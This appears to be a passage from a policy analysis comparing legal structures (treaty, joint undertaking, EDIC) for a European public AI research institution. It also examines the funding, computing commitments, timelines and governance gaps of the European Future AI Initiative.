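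Independence would be most valuable to an institution that tests other people's models. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could broker access to the most advanced systems and compare their safety, biases and robustness, which no single laboratory could do. A company would take a risk by showing its unreleased model to a body that a rival helped to fund.

The strongest argument for a treaty is its openness to countries outside the EU. Britain and Switzerland spent years outside Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, because of disputes with the EU that had little to do with science. Both remained full members of CERN, EMBL, ESO and ESA throughout. Non-EU countries usually join EU research bodies through an agreement with the EU, so their researchers can lose access when relations worsen. This would be a serious weakness for an AI institution founded under EU law that wanted researchers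 in London and Zurich.

### The case for a joint undertaking

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) had similar aims but reached a different conclusion. Its *Building CERN for AI* recommends a joint undertaking, a body that the EU can set up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run a research programme. The Commission proposes one, the European Parliament gives an opinion, and national ministers can adopt it by a qualified majority, so no single government can veto it. National parliaments don't have to ratify it.

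CFG asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare the legal forms of CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, EuroHPC, the European research infrastructure consortia and Imec, a Belgian research centre. The AI institution had to be able to hire freely, take public and private money, sell products, share benefits among its funders and start soon. It also had to remain under public control and admit non-EU countries as full members. The Good Lobby judged the joint undertaking the best fit, provided its founders adapt the rules.

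The comparison leaves out ESA, the treaty organisation with the most experience of sharing industrial benefits. It also leaves out the newest EU legal form, the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, which the seven governments have since chosen. CFG calls the findings preliminary. They are stronger evidence that a joint undertaking could work than that it is the best choice.

#### Speed

CFG's main example is EuroHPC, which the Commission proposed in January 2018 and which became operational ten months later. But seven countries had already signed a declaration supporting it in March 2017, and Commission staff managed it until it became autonomous in September 2020. Counted from the declaration, EuroHPC took 20 months to be legally established and three and a half years to become autonomous. CERN took a little less than five years to get from its first proposal to its convention.

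EuroHPC was therefore faster than any of the treaties, though the ten-month figure makes the difference look larger than it was. It also started with help from an existing organisation, much as ESA did. Its later work shows that an established joint undertaking can still be slow. Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, the initiative behind the AI gigafactories, in February 2025. The formal call was due in early 2026, according to Commersant's *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development*. Euronews reported that it opened on 30 July, almost 18 months after the announcement.

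#### Hiring

According to CFG, a joint undertaking can set flexible terms of employment and pay competitive salaries. But EuroHPC, which is a joint undertaking, recruited only 21 additional people in the period covered by the EU auditors' report on 2023, bringing its staff to 36. It blamed its small administration and the shortage of specialists. CFG adds that EuroHPC had voluntarily accepted restrictive rules on hiring and nationality, and that the division of responsibilities between its governing board and executive director was unclear.

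An AI institution could write better rules, but so could a treaty organisation. EMBL's members, for example, need only a two-thirds majority to change theirs. Either legal form leaves plenty of room for good pay. Governments hold salaries down because they are reluctant to pay an AI researcher several times what they pay a professor or a minister.

#### Accountability

CFG wants an institution with the pace of a start-up and the accountability of a public body. A board of member countries would have final control, and two expert boards would publish advice on whether the work served its mission and was safe to scale up. EU law has an advantage for accountability because the European Court of Auditors examines joint undertakings every year and the European Parliament votes on whether they have spent their money properly. CFG could cite EuroHPC's staffing trouble because the auditors had published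 it.

Treaty organisations answer mainly to their own councils. They also have outside auditors, but no international parliament questions their directors in public, and EMBL writes the published summaries of its own scientific reviews. An AI treaty could add stronger oversight, for example by letting members' national audit offices inspect the institution together. That would be worth doing for a body that might train dangerous models.

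Although the two camps prefer different legal forms, both want public control, partners outside the EU and long-term funding. CFG would invite Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding members. It would give trusted countries full votes and limit others to less sensitive work. It also concedes that €30–35 billion over three years cannot sustain the institution, because AI chips last about four years on average. A joint undertaking could start the work, but its members would soon need to make a lasting commitment like the one CAIRNE wants from a treaty.

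### The EDIC

The EU created the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a lighter legal form for digital projects run by several member states, through the European Parliament and Council's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022). At least three member states must apply together, and each must contribute money or other resources, such as staff or equipment. They send the Commission a project description and draft statutes, the consortium's internal rules.

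The Commission then consults a committee of national officials and decides whether to approve the EDIC. If it refuses, the governments can still cooperate by ordinary agreement under another name. Other EU countries may join later on fair terms. A country that contributes nothing can observe but not vote.

An assembly of members takes the main decisions and appoints a director. The statutes set each member's votes, so the founders could choose equal votes, like CERN's, or link votes to contributions. They can also admit non-EU countries, international organisations and private bodies, but EU members together must keep a majority of the votes. The Commission attends without a vote. If the EU helps pay for a project, the Commission can veto decisions that concern only the EU-funded work.

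An EDIC is liable for its own debts. Its members can lose no more than they have contributed, unless they accept a higher limit in the statutes, and the EU is not liable. These rules follow those for an older type of consortium for research facilities. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 723/2009* (2009) also requires those older consortia to insure themselves if their members' liability is limited. Limited liability makes it easier for a small country to join, but a lender will look closely at what the members have paid in. An EDIC that wanted to borrow for a data centre, as ESO has borrowed for its telescope, would probably need guarantees from its members.

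An EDIC lacks the immunities of CERN or EMBL. Its host country can exempt its purchases from value-added tax, but its staff pay ordinary income tax. An AI laboratory set up as an EDIC would therefore have to offer researchers a higher gross salary than EMBL does to match EMBL's take-home pay.

#### How fast an EDIC can start

The European Commission presents quick and flexible founding as one of the form's advantages, but the time it has taken to approve applications varies a good deal. The dates below come from two of its decisions, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025) on the Digital Commons and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2414* (2025) on IMPACTS, and from Europalov's *Konsortium for en europeisk digital infrastruktur (EUROPEUM-EDIC)* (2024).

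| EDIC | Purpose | Application | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPEUM | Blockchain services | 14 June 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 11 months |
| IMPACTS | Shared tools for public administration | 4 December 2024 | 2 December 2025 | 12 months |
| Digital Commons | Open-source software | 8 July 2025 | 29 October 2025 | Under 4 months |

Founders also lose time before applying and after approval. According to the European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026), countries chose an EDIC for a shared collection of genetic data in March 2023, produced a first draft that June and finished the application package only in February 2026. ALT-EDIC, the language-model consortium that now has 17 member states, took 11 months from approval to full operation. EUROPEUM appointed a director 17 months after approval, and a consortium for digital models of cities took 21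 months.

These histories resemble those of the treaty organisations on a smaller scale. Agreement among the founders can take longer than the legal procedure, and a new body needs time to recruit people. Even the slower cases moved much faster than EMBL or ESO, because there was far less money to divide and so less to argue about.

Countries outside the EU can also join an EDIC. Ukraine is a full member of the IMPACTS consortium, and Norway and Moldova are observers. Britain or Switzerland could in principle join an AI consortium in the same way. The EU members could together outvote them, as they already can on most decisions at CERN, but the EDIC rules guarantee the EU members that majority.

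### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a non-profit laboratory based on open science. It would take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than universities can provide. The founders hope it will keep talented people in Europe and lead to new companies.

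EFAI appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. That February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported early plans for research on AI agents, reinforcement learning, robots and "world models", which predict how an environment will respond to an action. The initiative's funding, location and leadership were still undecided. In April the Commission held the first meeting of a forum for developers, investors and other experts (European Commission, *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*).

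The Commission's June list of consortia in preparation did not include EFAI. If the two initiatives are the same project, it launched at least eight months late and without a finished legal body, although five governments joined in the meantime.

#### Commitments and plans

The announcement mixes money that partners have promised with support that governments intend to give.

| Part | What the founders announced | Status in December 2026 |
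|---|---|---|
| Private support | €800 million over five years | Initial commitment from partners including AMD and Schwarz Digits |
| Total initial funding | More than €1 billion | Announced, including the private €800 million |
| Public computing time | 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years | Planned by the participating countries |
| Legal form | An EDIC | Not yet established; the Commission has promised a fast track |
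| Opening | Second quarter of 2027 | Expected |

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives a June opening date, which is ambitious by the standards of earlier consortia. The Digital Commons EDIC, founded by five of EFAI's seven governments, had the quickest approval of the three in the table. NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026) reports that its founders chose a director who was to start on 1 April 2026, almost nine months after the application. At that pace, EFAI would have a director in late August 2027 even if its founders had applied on the day of the launch. To open by June, they would have to move faster or begin under a provisional arrangement, as CERN did.

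The private commitment averages €160 million a year, almost exactly what EMBL's members paid in ordinary contributions in 2025. At the €500,000 per person that Juijn and colleagues assumed, this would pay for 320 people and nothing else. If the full billion also lasts five years, EFAI will have a little over €200 million a year, about 2% of the yearly cost of Juijn and colleagues' CERN for AI.

The computing time is easier to picture as chips. A year has 8,760 hours, so

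100,000,000 GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 11,400 chips running all year

The countries would have to set aside about 14,300 chips to provide the planned GPU-hours at 80% use. The planned supply equals nearly half of JUPITER's capacity, if the hours are on comparable chips, or about a ninth of a large gigafactory's. At €1.30 to €3.20 per GPU-hour, it would be worth €130–320 million a year, or €650 million to €1.6 billion over five years. Governments have yet to confirm the plan, but it may therefore be worth as much as the companies' commitment.

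That is a generous amount for research on new methods but a small one for a frontier model, and the hours may not all be on one machine. If each of the seven countries supplied an equal share from its own supercomputer, each machine would provide the equivalent of only about 1,600 chips. Researchers could still run thousands of experiments or generate attempts for reinforcement learning at several sites. But for a single large training run, one country would have to give up most of a big machine for months while the others compensated it.

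CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, written before the planned launch in early 2026, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. According to the paper, the cost of developing such a model grows 3.5-fold each year. EFAI's funding and computing time would together be worth perhaps €330–520 million a year, and the planned amount of computing stays the same for five years. The founders' emphasis on research beyond large language models is sensible for a laboratory of this size, but it won't by itself give Europe a model that rivals the leading American ones.

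#### What EFAI shares with the older organisations

Like an ESA optional programme, EFAI starts with the countries that want to take part. The other 20 EU members cannot block it, and an EDIC must let them join later on fair terms. CERN's provisional council also began with a limited group, which made it easier to agree on a site and a machine. EFAI's seven members include the EU's three largest economies, so it can manage without the rest.

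EFAI's computing time is an in-kind contribution, as ESO's instruments are. ESO keeps accounts of the observing nights it owes, whereas EFAI would need to record the computing hours that each country had promised it and delivered. An hour on a five-year-old chip should count for less than an hour on a new one. Without such rules, governments would be tempted to offer machines their own researchers no longer wanted.

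The commitment to open science resembles CERN's and EMBL's, and it makes sharing easier because no member has to pay for access to published results. It fits less well with the security-sensitive research that CFG hoped the initiative would include, which a dedicated institution would do in-house. A laboratory can keep a few projects closed and publish the rest, but its members should decide which to close before a team discovers something dangerous, especially if companies have paid for the work.

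#### What is missing or unsettled

The companies' role is the biggest difference from the older organisations. They provide up to four-fifths of the initial cash, but less than half of the total once the public computing time is included. AMD sells AI chips, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, sells cloud services. Both could benefit if the laboratory's researchers built their software around those products. Hoos and Irgens would see this as the private influence that CERN's public funding prevents. The assembly could limit this influence by giving partners no control over purchasing and no early access to results, but the companies might then see little reason to contribute.

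The companies that EFAI hopes to create again raise the question of what members get in return for their contributions. If Finland supplies computing time and a team starts a successful business in Paris, Finland may get little beyond the published research. EFAI's founders could give the consortium a small stake in each company, or let every member's researchers use the results on the same terms. Neither method requires a return coefficient, but whichever they choose has to be in place before anyone knows which country will profit.

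EFAI also has no contribution scale that would still bind its members after a change of government. Its statutes could create one, with a minimum payment from each member and a penalty for leaving early. The announced private funding and computing plan both cover five years, less than the seven years that CERN's first members had to stay in the organization. A researcher recruited in 2028 for a five-year project would need support until 2033, two years after the initial commitments are likely to end.

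EFAI's scientific leadership will matter at least as much as its statutes. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member of EFAI's advisory committee. Advisers can suggest projects, but a director has to choose among them, cancel some and refuse requests from governments and companies. CFG recommends a director who understands both research and politics, and decision-making that does not require consensus. EFAI's members will need to give the director authority over the chips as well as the staff, because seven founding governments, the Commission and several companies are involved.
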